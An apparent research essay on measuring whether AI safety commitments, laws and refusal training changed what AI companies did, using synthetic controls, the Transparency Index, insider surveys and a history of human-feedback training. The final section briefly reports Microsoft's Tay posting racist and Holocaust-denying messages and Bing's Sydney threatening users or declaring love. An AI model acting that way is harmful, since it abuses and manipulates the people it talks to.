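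The network of people best explains how ideas spread, and it extends to companies. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, has pointed out that Anthropic's early staff came from OpenAI. But the network has no clear boundary, and if it includes everyone who knew how to test a frontier model, it was bound to be necessary. The answer also depends on how the network is removed. If the former OpenAI staff had stayed at OpenAI, the British government could have relied more on academics such as Yarin Gal and Chris Summerfield, the two Oxford professors who served alongside Irving as research directors. If those staff had never worked on AI safety, the academics might have had far less to build on.

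Whether to consider the counterfactual for a person or an institution depends on the decision being made. A government choosing whether to set up an institute should count the staff it could attract as part of the effect, while a foundation funding one researcher should ask who would otherwise do the work. Three institutes may not be three independent pieces of evidence that testing was bound to happen if many of their senior staff used to work together.

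## Can synthetic controls work with so few companies and countries?

Economists have a method for estimating the effect of an event on a single company or country, even with only a few independent cases to compare. They build a stand-in for the affected case, called a synthetic control, from a weighted average of unaffected ones. Researchers have used the method to study gun laws, minimum wages and immigration, according to *Using Synthetic Controls* (Abadie, 2021), a guide by one of the method's inventors. None of the studies of AI safeguards discussed so far uses it.

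### Building a synthetic company

The researcher first chooses an outcome to measure, a treated case (the one that experienced the event) and a donor pool of similar cases that didn't experience it. Each donor then gets a weight. No weight can be negative and the weights must add up to one, so the synthetic control always stays within the range of the donors. The researcher picks the weights that best match the treated case before the event, on the outcome and on other characteristics that help predict it. The same weights then show what would probably have happened afterwards:

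estimated effect = treated case's score − (weight of A × A's score + weight of B × B's score + …)

Suppose one company signs a safety promise and two similar companies, A and B, don't. An outside group scores all three on their safety practices, twice before the promise and once after it. (All the scores are invented.)

| | First score | Second score | Score after the promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signer | 40 | 50 | 75 |
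| Donor A | 30 | 40 | 55 |
| Donor B | 60 | 70 | 80 |
| Synthetic signer | 40 | 50 | 63.3 |

Weighting A by 2/3 and B by 1/3 reproduces both of the signer's earlier scores, since 2/3 × 30 + 1/3 × 60 = 40 and 2/3 × 40 + 1/3 × 70 = 50. After the promise, the same weights give 63.3, so the estimated effect is 75 − 63.3 = 11.7 points. A before-and-after comparison would have put the effect at 25 points, the signer's entire gain.

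Abadie's main example is the effect of German reunification in 1990 on income per head in West Germany. The average of 16 other industrialized countries was a poor match for West Germany even before 1990. A mixture of 42% Austria, 22% United States, 16% Japan, 11% Switzerland and 9% Netherlands matched it closely for thirty years, but after reunification the mixture's income per head rose above West Germany's. Because the mixture contains only five countries, anyone who knows them can judge whether it makes sense.

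Abadie describes two further checks. When researchers pretended reunification had happened in 1980, the synthetic West Germany still tracked the real one until about 1990, so the gap wasn't just due to a bad match. They also removed each of the five countries in turn, and the estimated effect on income stayed negative every time.

### When the event changes a donor too

Synthetic controls are as vulnerable to interference as any other comparison. Suppose donor A copied some of the signer's new practices, which raised its score to 55 from the 46 it would have had if nobody had signed. Since donor A has a weight of 2/3, the synthetic signer's score is too high by 2/3 × 9 = 6 points, and the true effect of the promise is 17.7 points rather than the estimated 11.7.

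The researcher could drop A, but that leaves only B, which scored 20 points more than the signer before the promise. The German study has the same problem, because reunification may have affected Austria, the donor with the largest weight. *The inclusive synthetic control method* (Di Stefano and Mellace, 2026) found that leaving Austria out made the match much worse. It also made the estimated loss of income about 42% larger, on average, than the estimate from the paper's own method, which keeps affected donors and corrects for the spillover.

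Their correction is to also build a synthetic control for each affected donor, with the treated case among its donors. For Germany, this gives two equations with two unknowns, the effects on West Germany and on Austria, and the researcher solves them together.

The correction would fail badly for the three invented companies. The first equation is

effect on signer − 2/3 × effect on A = 11.7

The second should come from a synthetic version of A, but A scored lower than both other companies before the promise, so no weighted average of them can match it. The closest match is the signer alone, which scored 10 points too high. Using it anyway gives

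effect on A − effect on signer = 55 − 75 = −20

Solving the two equations gives an estimated effect on the signer of −5 points, while the true effect is 17.7. Di Stefano and Mellace warn that the correction can magnify matching errors when affected cases have large weights in one another's synthetic controls, as the signer and A do here.

The method also requires the researcher to know in advance which donors the event might have affected, and at least one donor must be completely unaffected. Every AI developer could read Anthropic's first safety policy, so an unaffected donor would be hard to find for a study of its influence.

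### Could the gap be chance?

To find out whether a gap is unusual, researchers run placebo tests. They repeat the calculation for every donor, each time pretending that this donor was the treated case. If the fake events often produce gaps as large as the real one, the real gap isn't convincing. Some donors are hard to match even before the event, so researchers usually divide each case's gap after the event by its mismatch before it, and then calculate

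p = (number of cases whose ratio is at least as large as the treated case's) / N

where N is the total number of cases, including the treated one. A small p means that a gap like this would rarely come up by chance, and researchers conventionally look for 0.05 or less. But the treated case always counts itself, so p can never be lower than 1/N. With 16 companies, as many as Wang and colleagues scored on the White House commitments, the minimum is 0.0625. Even an enormous effect would miss the usual standard, which requires at least 20 cases. With 17 countries, the German study can't reach it either.

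*Inference for Synthetic Controls via Refined Placebo Tests* (Lei and Sudijono, 2025) introduces a version of the placebo test that leaves out two cases at a time instead of one. Sixteen companies form 120 pairs, so p can take many more values and can fall below 1/16. The drawback is a weaker guarantee on false alarms. With 16 companies and a threshold of 0.05, their rate is guaranteed only to be at most 6.25%. The actual rate may be lower. In simulations using cigarette sales in 30 American states, it stayed below the chosen threshold of 2%, although the theoretical guarantee was only 3.3%.

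When Lei and Sudijono applied the refinement to California's 1988 increase in tobacco taxes, with 39 states, the p-value fell only from 0.026 to 0.024.

Both tests start by assuming that every case was equally likely to be the treated one, which is a more serious problem for AI. Lei and Sudijono found that the California result could lose significance if some states' chances differed from an equal share by a factor of more than about 1.4. Anthropic was surely many times more likely to publish the first frontier safety policy than Midjourney, which makes image generators. It can also be unclear what would count as a placebo event. Abadie, for example, asks which country France would have reunified with.

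### How AI data compare with Abadie's requirements

The credibility of a synthetic control depends on how closely and for how long it matched the treated case before the event. With only a few observations, a mixture of donors can match the treated case by luck, and the risk grows with the number of donors. The match in the invented example is perfect, but it rests on only two scores. The California study had 19 years of data from before the tax increase, and the German one had 30.

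AI companies have nothing comparable. ChatGPT came out eight months before the first companies signed the White House commitments, so most developers had barely begun to offer a chatbot whose refusals anyone could measure. Older data wouldn't necessarily help. Abadie warns that long records can hide changes in how the cases behave. A company may have been a research laboratory with no product in 2019, so its practices then are weak evidence of what it would have done in 2024.

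The donors must resemble the treated case and must not have gone through a similar event. These requirements conflict in AI because the leading developers tend to sign the same promises. For example, every member of the Frontier Model Forum signed the White House commitments, so a synthetic OpenAI could not include Google, Anthropic or Microsoft, the companies most like it.

Leaders are also hard to match because a weighted average can't exceed its highest value. If Anthropic had the best safety practices before an event, no weighted average of other companies would equal it. The companies that people most often credit with safeguards are therefore among the hardest to study this way. Abadie suggests comparing changes in scores instead of levels, which can solve the problem but tends to make the data noisier.

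If companies react to an event before it happens, the researcher can set its starting date earlier in the data. This removes only a small share of 30 years of observations, but it would remove much of the little data available for the Paris deadline.

Countries have longer records than companies, but few have a frontier developer or an institute that tests models. There are enough American states for a placebo test, where the lowest possible p-value would be 0.02. But ChatGPT probably refuses the same requests in Ohio as in California, so the method would suit only safeguards that differ from state to state, such as rules for how local hospitals use AI.

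### The Transparency Index as data

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is one of the few measures that has followed AI companies over several years. Researchers at Stanford and other universities score each company on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what it discloses, such as the size of its training data or the risks it tested for before release. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, describe all three rounds:

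| Round | Companies | Average score | Top score | Who compiled the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | The researchers |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | The companies |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Seven companies, and the researchers for the other six |

Much of the 21-point rise in 2024 came from a change in method that let companies include previously unpublished information in their reports. On average, they revealed something new on 16.6 indicators. In 2025 the researchers rewrote the indicators, leaving only nine of the 100 unchanged. A company could once get a point for vaguely stating that its model could do "text generation", but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained for. Stanford University (2025) told readers to keep the new criteria in mind when looking at the 17-point fall.

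Under the new criteria, IBM and Writer gained points, while Meta lost 29 and Mistral lost 37. If the criteria had lowered every company's score equally, their effect would cancel out when researchers compared a company with its synthetic version. Some of the differences may reflect real changes in openness, but researchers can't separate these from the effects of the new indicators using total scores alone.

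Who compiled each company's transparency report also matters. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of contacted companies that agreed to write their own report fell from 74% to 30%. Anthropic wrote its own in 2024 but not in 2025, while Amazon, Google and OpenAI wrote theirs in both years. Companies that write their own reports tend to score higher. A synthetic control for Anthropic built from those three companies could therefore make it look as if some event had reduced Anthropic's transparency, when part of the gap came from who wrote the report.

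The first round of scores came three months after the White House commitments and a month after Anthropic's safety policy, so there are no earlier scores for fitting a synthetic control to either. Two rounds came before the Seoul commitments, counting one published the same month, and one came after. Each of the three rounds used a different method. Only six companies appear in all three, so the smallest possible p-value in a standard placebo test is 1/6, or about 0.17. Among those six, Meta and OpenAI fell from the top two places in the first round to the bottom two in the third, which suggests that weights fitted to the first round would predict the third very poorly.

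The Index also changes what it measures. At the end of 2024, most of the companies that Wang and colleagues scored had published nothing about how they protected model weights. A year later, eight of the thirteen companies in the Index had published something, partly because taking part led some of them to disclose new information. After the researchers sent out draft scores in 2025, companies gained an average of 9.7 points by correcting or adding to their reports, nearly as much as the estimated effect of the promise in the invented example. Anyone who used the Index to estimate a government's effect on companies would also have to account for the effect of the Index.

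The Index can still provide a useful baseline. Companies that had signed the EU's Code of Practice, including xAI, scored 11.2 points higher on average than those that hadn't. Wan and colleagues think the code was too new to have affected how much companies disclosed. (One of the Index's leaders helped write the code.) If they are right, the signers were already more open, and an 11-point gap in a future study wouldn't be evidence that the code had increased disclosure.

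A better dataset would apply one fixed set of indicators to archived documents and score every company for each quarter since 2022. This would take a lot of work, but AI can now do some of it. For the six companies that wrote no report in 2025, an AI agent found extra information on an average of 13 indicators per company, but on 8 it missed information that the human team had found. Experts still had to remove irrelevant results. Sixteen quarters of data would also be less informative than sixteen independent observations, because a company that publishes a policy usually still has it three months later.

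Researchers could also publish their weights before the next law or promise takes effect. Abadie recommends this because calculating the weights requires no data from after the event. Doing so would prevent researchers from trying different donors until they got the result they wanted.

### Comparing combinations of conditions

Qualitative comparative analysis, which the sociologist Charles Ragin introduced in the 1980s, is another method for small numbers of cases. The researcher records whether each case had certain conditions and whether the outcome occurred, then puts cases with the same conditions in the same row of a truth table. If every case in a row had the outcome, that combination of conditions may have been enough to produce it. The method suits AI safeguards in one respect, because it allows for more than one sufficient combination.

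The table below applies it to the sixteen original signatories of the Seoul commitments. As before, IBM and Samsung count as not having published a framework.

| Forum member | Signed White House commitments | American | Companies | Published by December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | 6 of 6 |
| No | Yes | Yes | IBM, Inflection | 0 of 2 |
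| No | Yes | No | Cohere | 1 of 1 |
| No | No | Yes | xAI | 1 of 1 |
| No | No | No | G42, Mistral, Naver, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | 2 of 6 |

The table is useful for ruling out simple claims. Cohere, xAI, G42 and Naver published frameworks without belonging to the Frontier Model Forum, so companies didn't need to be members to publish. IBM and Inflection signed the White House commitments but didn't publish frameworks, so signing wasn't enough to ensure that a company would publish one.

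This kind of comparison is much worse at identifying causes. In the table, IBM and Inflection differ from the six Forum members only in membership, but the members also include the developers with the most advanced models, which could be why they published. IBM and Inflection differ from xAI only in having signed the White House commitments, yet only xAI published. Read literally, this would mean that the commitments stopped American companies outside the Forum from publishing safety frameworks, which is absurd. The pattern is based on comparing one company with two others, and it would disappear if IBM's summary of its existing practices counted as a framework.

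In the last row, companies with the same three conditions had different outcomes, so something else must have mattered. The usual remedy is to add conditions, but each one doubles the number of possible combinations. Five conditions give 32 combinations, so sixteen companies would leave at least half the rows empty. Eventually every company has a row to itself, and the table fits the data perfectly without testing anything.

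### Comparing companies around a legal cut-off

Laws that apply only to companies above a certain size allow the same kind of comparison as narrow referendum results. Under California's Senate Bill 53, a developer must publish a safety framework if it has trained or begun training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A developer with revenue of $510 million should otherwise be much like one with $490 million, so if only the first publishes a framework, the law is probably the reason.

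There are too few companies for this method. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that the law covers about five to eight, including Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, whose parent companies have revenues hundreds of times the law's cut-off. Comparing Microsoft with a small startup would bring back the differences the method is supposed to remove.

Companies might also choose which side of a threshold to be on. Brookings reports a concern that some could stay just below the computing threshold or organize their business to stay under the revenue threshold. A company that did so to avoid publishing a framework would be a misleading comparison for one that didn't mind publishing.

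Comparing developers just above and just below $500 million in revenue would also test only part of the law. Developers below that threshold that have trained a large enough model must still publish a shorter transparency report and tell the state about serious safety incidents, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). The comparison could show what the duty to publish a framework achieved, but not the effect of requirements that apply to both groups.

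The computing threshold is difficult to use for a different reason. Outsiders often can't tell who is above it. In the 2025 Transparency Index, only IBM and Writer disclosed how much computing power their final training run used. People can also disagree about which computing counts toward the threshold. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* points out that developers now use a lot of computing power to generate training data and to train models for reasoning, and that rules often leave this out.

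The changes to the bill's revenue threshold may offer a better test than the final threshold. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection first added a threshold of $100 million, to avoid overburdening small startups, and legislators later raised it to $500 million in response to opponents. Any large-model developer with revenue between the two amounts would have had reason to expect the duty and then been exempt from it. If such a company published a framework anyway, it didn't need the legal duty to do so, though it may have been finishing work it began because of the earlier draft.

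The law's revenue threshold may change again. The state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and can recommend changes, according to the National Law Review. If legislators lowered the threshold to $100 million, some developers might come under the framework duty for the first time on a known date. Researchers could record those companies' practices before the change and compare their later progress with that of developers the law already covered. With only three or four newly covered companies, the result would be uncertain, but the companies wouldn't have chosen to be covered.

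## Can insiders say what their organization would have done anyway?

If a developer is exempt from California's requirement to publish a framework but publishes one anyway, outsiders can't tell whether it always meant to, but the people who wrote the framework might know.

Companies rarely publish some of the evidence that insiders see, such as a draft from before a summit, a budget with no money for outside testing, or an option that executives considered and rejected. We know only from what OpenAI told the Italian regulator that it was documenting its legal basis for training more than a month before Italy suspended ChatGPT.

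But insiders can also be wrong, or have reasons to mislead. After a company publishes a framework, employees may forget how close it came to not publishing. A safety researcher may know that a framework was nearly ready, but not that an executive planned to block it. Loyal employees may want to believe that their employer needed no prompting. Lawyers may prefer to call a change voluntary, as OpenAI did with its age checks in Italy, because admitting that a regulator forced it could imply that the company had broken the law. A policy director who negotiated a promise looks more important if the promise mattered. Answers that reduce the speaker's credit, such as Paul Christiano's view that training on human feedback was coming anyway, are more believable.

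### Free riders

American utilities have been asking this kind of question since at least the 1980s. They offer customers rebates on efficient appliances, and some of the money goes to "free riders", who would have bought the same appliance without a rebate. In *What Are the Net Impacts of Residential Rebate Programs?*, McRae, George and Koved (1988) reviewed ten evaluations and concluded that 67% to 75% of participants were free riders. Rebates appeal to people already shopping for an efficient appliance, much as a safety promise can appeal to companies already willing to act.

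Evaluators of these programs use a formula for the net effect:

net savings = gross savings − free riders' savings + spillover + market effects

Spillover here means savings the program caused but did not pay for, for example when a neighbor copies a participant. Market effects are wider changes, such as shops stocking more efficient models.

Froio, Kumar and Felder (2020) examined 120 evaluations from 2006 to 2018 and found that most estimates of free riding and spillover came from surveys. Evaluators usually expressed both as percentages, which can't simply be added together if they are percentages of different totals. Suppose eight companies publish frameworks after signing a promise, and half of them would have published anyway (free riding). Of two companies that didn't sign, one publishes because the signers did (spillover). The promise accounts for 8 − 4 + 1 = 5 frameworks, rather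 than the eight you would get by treating the two 50% figures as cancelling out.

*Evaluating net energy savings*, a case study from the European project EPATEE, says that free-rider surveys can err in either direction. People may exaggerate free riding because they are happy with a purchase and now believe they would have made it without the rebate, or because they want to give a respectable answer. They may understate it if they hope the rebates will continue. An AI company that wants a reputation for safety seems more likely to exaggerate what it would have done anyway.

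An honest answer can also mislead if it leaves out earlier influence. A factory manager may truthfully say that a utility's rebate made no difference this year, because the utility's advice had already persuaded the factory to buy efficient motors three years ago. Likewise, a developer that says the Seoul promise didn't matter might have been responding to earlier conversations with British officials. Evaluators haven't agreed on how to handle such cases. *Estimating Net Savings*, a guide from the American national laboratory NREL, describes even the definition of net savings as unsettled.

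Surveys can still catch mistakes that statistics miss. *Limitations of econometric evaluation of nonrandomized residential energy efficiency programs* reports that in a simple statistical analysis of rebates in Northern California, taking part seemed to raise a household's electricity use by 7.2%. After asking households about their purchases, the researchers concluded that the analysis was probably measuring the effect of buying a new appliance rather than that of the rebate. Insiders may similarly be able to identify the realistic alternative, even if they can't say how much difference the actor made.

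### Checking the answers against experiments

In 2014, Mueller, Gaus and Rech proposed asking participants after a program to rate where they stand now and where they would stand if they had never taken part. The difference between the two ratings is the estimated effect. The 2014 study compared these estimates with results from a nonrandom control group. *Retrospective Pretest and Counterfactual Self-Report* (Lam and Valencia, 2019) describes the agreement between the two methods as modest, both in that study and in a later randomized one.

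A larger test gave better results. *Treatment Effect Estimation Using Self-Estimated Counterfactuals Under Varying Conditions* (Mueller and Gaus, 2018) reports 40 small experiments with 800 people recruited online. In each experiment, ten people watched a seven-minute video about organ donation and ten didn't. The viewers then estimated how they would have answered questions about their knowledge or attitudes if they had never seen it. On average, the effect calculated from their answers was 0.12 standard deviations smaller than the effect calculated from the control group (95% confidence interval for this error, −0.32 to 0.08). The video's actual effects were 1.27 standard deviations on self-rated knowledge and 0.32 on attitudes.

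This is encouraging, but only the average was accurate. In individual experiments the error ranged from −1.46 to +0.79 standard deviations, which is about what chance would produce in such small groups. Averaging the answers of 400 viewers removes a lot of random error that would remain with three executives. The viewers also answered immediately after a short video, so they could remember what they had thought ten minutes before. Mueller and Gaus note that their 2015 study found the method less accurate for people's behavior than for their attitudes, perhaps because behavior has so many other causes. A company's decision to adopt a safeguard also has many other causes.

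When people are asked what would have happened otherwise, they may just describe how things were before. Lam and Valencia randomly divided 81 graduate students into two groups. One group rated the research skills they had just before starting their degree, and the other rated the skills they would have now if they had never enrolled. The average ratings were nearly identical, although the students had been in their programs for an average of about two and a half years and might have learned something elsewhere in that time. If insiders do the same, they will repeat the mistake of a before-and-after comparison, for example by concluding that a company with no plans for a framework in April 2024 would never have written one.

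Participants in job programs seem to make a similar mistake. *Are Participants Good Evaluators?* (Smith, Whalley and Wilcox, 2021) compared participants' judgments of three American programs with estimates from randomized experiments. It found essentially no relationship in two programs and a modest one in the third, possibly because its survey worded the question differently. An earlier paper, *Are Program Participants Good Evaluators?* (2020), found that participants' judgments of one job training program did correlate with how much help they had received, how well they were doing, and how much their situation had changed since before the program.

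McKenzie (2016), in *Can business owners form accurate counterfactuals?*, surveyed entrants in a competition for business grants averaging $50,000. Winners estimated what would have happened if they had lost, and losers what would have happened if they had won. Winners overestimated how much the grant had improved their chances of running a business and how much it had helped their firms grow. Losers were fairly accurate about their chances of running a business with the grant but greatly overestimated how much their firms would have grown. The answers also couldn't be used to identify which groups benefited most.

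However, in a study of cash grants and training for young people in Africa, Jakiela and co-authors found that participants had "remarkably accurate beliefs" about how the program affected their choice of occupation. People may find it easier to judge whether something concrete, such as opening a shop, would have happened than how large a change would have been. If so, an insider's view on whether a framework would have existed deserves more trust than their view on how much stricter a promise made it.

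### What experts supported in May 2023

Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) surveyed experts two months before the White House commitments for *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*. They asked 92 experts from companies, universities and civil society whether they agreed with 50 statements about what leading AI developers should do, and 51 of them replied. Of these, 98% agreed at least somewhat that developers should assess risks before release, test for dangerous capabilities, let third parties audit their models, restrict how people use them, and conduct red-teaming.

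The survey is good evidence that the White House didn't introduce these ideas to the field, but much weaker evidence that companies would have adopted them anyway. Respondents were judging what developers ought to do, and agreeing didn't commit them to anything. An employee who favors outside audits may have no say over the budget for them, and a chief executive may support them but not want to go first. The 41 experts who didn't reply may also have been less enthusiastic.

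Outside audits and red-teaming both had 98% support, so support can't explain why one spread faster than the other. OpenAI had already used outside experts to red-team GPT-4 before the survey came out, while six companies were still making new promises about audits in September 2026. A survey of company staff would be more useful here if it asked how likely their employer is to commission an outside audit by a certain date if no government asks for one.

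### How to interview insiders

An interviewer should ask about one decision with a specific date. If a company published its framework in February 2025, the interviewer might ask, "Suppose the Seoul summit had gone ahead, but no government had asked you to promise a framework. What is the chance that you would have published one by December 2025?" The respondent then knows to imagine the summit without the governments' request. The interviewer should also ask separately what the company was planning before the summit and what else changed afterwards, so that the respondent is less likely to give the old plan as the answer.

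Asking respondents for probabilities at several dates is more informative than asking for a yes or no. If a respondent gives a 20% chance of publication without the promise by February 2025, 50% by that December and 80% by the end of 2026, their median estimate of the delay is about ten months. The interviewer should also ask whether a later framework would have been weaker. Rathbun did something similar for energy programs in 1992 by considering the efficiency of what customers would otherwise have bought. Probabilities make errors easier to measure, but they don't remove bias, as McKenzie's winners showed.

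It helps to interview people with opposed interests, such as the policy director who negotiated the promise, a manager who thought it would slow down releases, and someone who has since left the company. Interviewing them separately keeps them from agreeing on a story during the interview, though they may already have adopted the one in the company's press release.

The interviewer should then ask for documents, preferably everything about the framework from a fixed period, because otherwise the company can hand over only the drafts that support its account. A budget request or job advertisement is usually better evidence than a statement of intent, since it shows the company was ready to spend money. Missing documents are weaker evidence, especially at a small company where people make plans in conversation.

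Finally, the interviewer can include questions with known answers to see whose judgment to trust. Some should resemble the real question, such as whether the company offered a certain safeguard in a country that didn't require it, or kept working on one after a bill failed. They should be about cases that the respondent has to estimate rather than remember. Each answer gets a score of

(probability given − outcome)²

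where the outcome is 1 if the thing happened and 0 if it didn't. An 80% answer scores 0.04 if the thing happened and 0.64 if it didn't. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. A good score doesn't guarantee good judgment about the real question, whose answer nobody can check.

### Combining three conflicting answers

Suppose three people give these chances that their company would have published by December 2025 without the governments' request (all the figures are invented):

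| Respondent | Chance of publishing anyway | Average test score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy director | 30% | 0.08 | 1/2 |
| Safety researcher | 60% | 0.12 | 1/3 |
| Former product manager | 90% | 0.24 | 1/6 |

Before averaging the answers, the interviewer should check that all three people imagined the same counterfactual. If the policy director imagined no government pressure at all while the product manager assumed that European rules were still coming, the interviewer should ask again with a more precise question.

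If the disagreement remains, one option is to weight each person by 1 divided by their test score, as in the table. This gives an average of 50%, compared with 60% if everyone counts equally. With only a few test questions, the scores will be partly luck, so it is safer to report both averages and the full range from 30% to 90%.

Documents can then shift the estimate. Suppose the company shows a detailed draft written before the summit, and companies that would have published anyway are three times as likely to have such a draft as companies that wouldn't. The draft triples the odds that the company would have published anyway, which raises a probability of 50% to 75% and one of 60% to 82%. At 75%, the request raised the company's chance of having a framework by 25 percentage points. If the same were true of all seven companies that published after Seoul, the request would account for 7 ×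 0.25 = 1.75 frameworks on average.

### Forecasts recorded in advance

Averaging the three people's answers can't remove the hindsight bias they share, since all three know that the company did publish. The best protection is to ask before the outcome is known. While a legislature is considering a bill, researchers could ask staff at the affected companies how likely their company is to adopt the safeguard by a certain date if the bill passes, and how likely if it fails. Answers of 95% and 60% would mean that staff expect the law to raise the chance of adoption by 35 percentage points.

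Events will later show whether one of these two forecasts was accurate. Over many bills, some of which fail, researchers can score both kinds of forecast. If someone had collected forecasts in the summer of 2024, before Governor Newsom vetoed California's frontier AI bill, we could now check what insiders expected companies to do without it. We can't check in the same way what insiders later say would have happened if an enacted law had failed. A forecast is also more useful than a company's statement of its plans, because it allows for the possibility that the company won't carry them out.

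People who are asked early still have a stake in the answer. A company that opposes a bill has a reason to say it would adopt the safeguard anyway, because that makes the law look unnecessary. Researchers could reduce this incentive by keeping individual answers confidential and releasing only the combined results after the vote. Forecasters can also be wrong for reasons other than hindsight, as the losing applicants in McKenzie's study were about how much a grant would help their firms grow.

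The two forecasts may also describe worlds that differ in more than the law. If the public loses interest in AI safety, a bill is more likely to fail, and companies might also do less. The difference between the forecasts would then include some of the effect of public concern as well as the effect of the law. It is better to ask about a failure that would reveal little about public opinion, such as legislators running out of time to vote on a bill that had enough support to pass.

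## Would refusal training have emerged from commercial brand risk alone?

Paul Christiano thinks human-feedback training, the technique OpenAI used to teach ChatGPT to decline requests, was coming anyway. But a technique can exist for years before any company uses it in a product, and a company that does so still has to choose what the product will refuse. The technique, the decision to use it and the choice of what to refuse may have different causes, so each needs its own test.

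Brand risk is the obvious commercial explanation for all three. A chatbot that praises Hitler embarrasses the company that made it and may drive away customers, advertisers and investors. To find out whether that would have been enough, we can imagine removing the researchers who worked on these methods because they feared dangerous AI. Large language models, competition between companies and journalists looking for bad behavior all stay. The safeguard has to appear by the end of 2023, about a year after ChatGPT. (Chinese developers also have a legal duty to make their models refuse, so the question is about companies elsewhere.)

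### From Tay to Sydney

Microsoft launched a chatbot called Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Tay was soon posting racist and sexist messages and claiming that the Holocaust never happened (Ingram, *Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile*, 2016). Microsoft took it offline and apologized for tweets that "do not represent who we are or what we stand for" (*Learning from Tay's introduction*, 2016). The company had built in a lot of filtering and stress-tested the chatbot before launch, but had missed the weakness that a group of users exploited.

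Human-feedback training grew out of a different worry. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, cited "concerns about misalignment between our values and the objectives of our RL systems". (RL is reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it.) They worked with Atari games and simulated robots. A person watched two short clips of the system's behavior and picked the better one, and a second model learned to predict these choices by giving each clip a score, r:

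P(person prefers A to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

If A scores 2 and B scores 0, the person should prefer A about 88% of the time. The system then trained until its behavior earned high scores. It learned to do a backflip from about an hour of human feedback, although nobody knew how to write a formula for a good one.

OpenAI then applied the method to language models in two projects, neither of which taught a model to refuse anything. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) used it on GPT-2 and called such work "key to making RL practical and safe for real-world tasks". In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used it to train models to write better summaries, and were "motivated in part by longer-term concerns about the misalignment of AI systems".

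In October 2020, Facebook researchers published what is recognizably refusal training, using simpler methods than reinforcement learning. In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues wanted chatbots that were pleasant to talk to but would "minimize their use of offensive language". They ran a classifier over the chatbot's training conversations and, wherever it flagged something offensive, replaced the reply with a deflection. In one example, they replaced an insult with an offer to talk about paddleboarding. They then trained the chatbot to imitate the altered conversations.

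Four papers followed within five months:

- In December 2021, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, described Anthropic's goal as "to align general-purpose AI systems with human preferences and values". They wrote that an assistant should politely refuse to help with a dangerous act such as building a bomb.
- In January 2022, Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022), in *LaMDA*, presented Google's chatbot. It wrote several possible replies, and a classifier trained on crowdworkers' judgments removed the unsafe ones. The safety objectives came from Google's published AI principles, and included avoiding "unintended results that create risks of harm".
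- In March, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described InstructGPT, which OpenAI was already selling. They wanted to "increase the positive impact of large language models" by training them to do what people want.
- In April, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used human feedback to train Anthropic's models to refuse. They wanted assistants that were "helpful, honest, and harmless", and added that such models would probably be "more user-friendly and deployable".

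That November, Meta withdrew the public demo of Galactica, a model trained on scientific papers, after three days of criticism that it wrote confident-sounding nonsense. ChatGPT came out about two weeks later. In February 2023 Microsoft launched a chatbot in its search engine, Bing. In long conversations the chatbot sometimes called itself Sydney, threatened users or declared its love for them. Microsoft responded by limiting each conversation to five turns.

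### "Sooner or later"

Christiano and Oliver Habryka argued in early 2023 about what would have happened without OpenAI's research. Habryka thought that human-feedback training had made chatbots commercially successful and so sped up a dangerous race. Christiano replied that it was "definitely going to be done sooner or later", and that his team's work was beneficial because it made this happen earlier. He thought that without human-feedback training, companies would have used substitutes that worked nearly as well, such as training a model to imitate good answers. In his view, ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was free, easy to use and the first chance many people had to see how good language models had become. He also thought that John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, would have developed human-feedback training or something equally good anyway, because Schulman specialized in reinforcement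 learning.

Habryka answered that human-feedback training was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He said that no other lab focused on capabilities had built its own version of this training in the 18 months between them. Anthropic had, but he didn't count it because so many of its staff came from OpenAI. He didn't count Schulman either, because Schulman also cared about safety. A team at a company with no such connections would have persuaded him more.

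Christiano's answer that the research was inevitable reduces his credit for it, but also his blame, and he was responding to a charge of having done harm. Habryka recalled that supporters of the research used to tell him it might well not happen without them, which made it sound more valuable. Christiano said he had never thought it wouldn't happen. Both men had a position to defend, so the published record is a better guide.

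Earlier and parallel research supports Christiano on whether the technique would have appeared. In their 2017 paper, he and his coauthors acknowledge that they follow the same basic approach as work by Riad Akrour and colleagues from 2012 and 2014, and they present their main contribution as making it work at a larger scale. Ziegler and colleagues note that a team led by Florian Böhm was also using human judgments to train a summarizer at the same time. But Böhm's team had ratings of about 2,500 summaries, while OpenAI paid for 60,000 comparisons and used larger models. Christiano recalls that before 2017 most machine-learning researchers he talked to considered training on expensive human judgments impractical.

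Habryka's argument about timing needs two corrections. OpenAI released GPT-3 in mid-2020, about two and a half years before ChatGPT; eighteen months is closer to the gap between GPT-3 and InstructGPT. The argument also leaves out DeepMind, which used human-feedback training in its GopherCite model in March 2022 and in a chatbot called Sparrow that September. Geoffrey Irving co-wrote both papers, and before joining DeepMind he had started the OpenAI team that first applied the method to language models. If anything, the corrections strengthen Habryka's case, because the three labs that had the technique before ChatGPT all shared people, which makes them closer to one independent case than to three.

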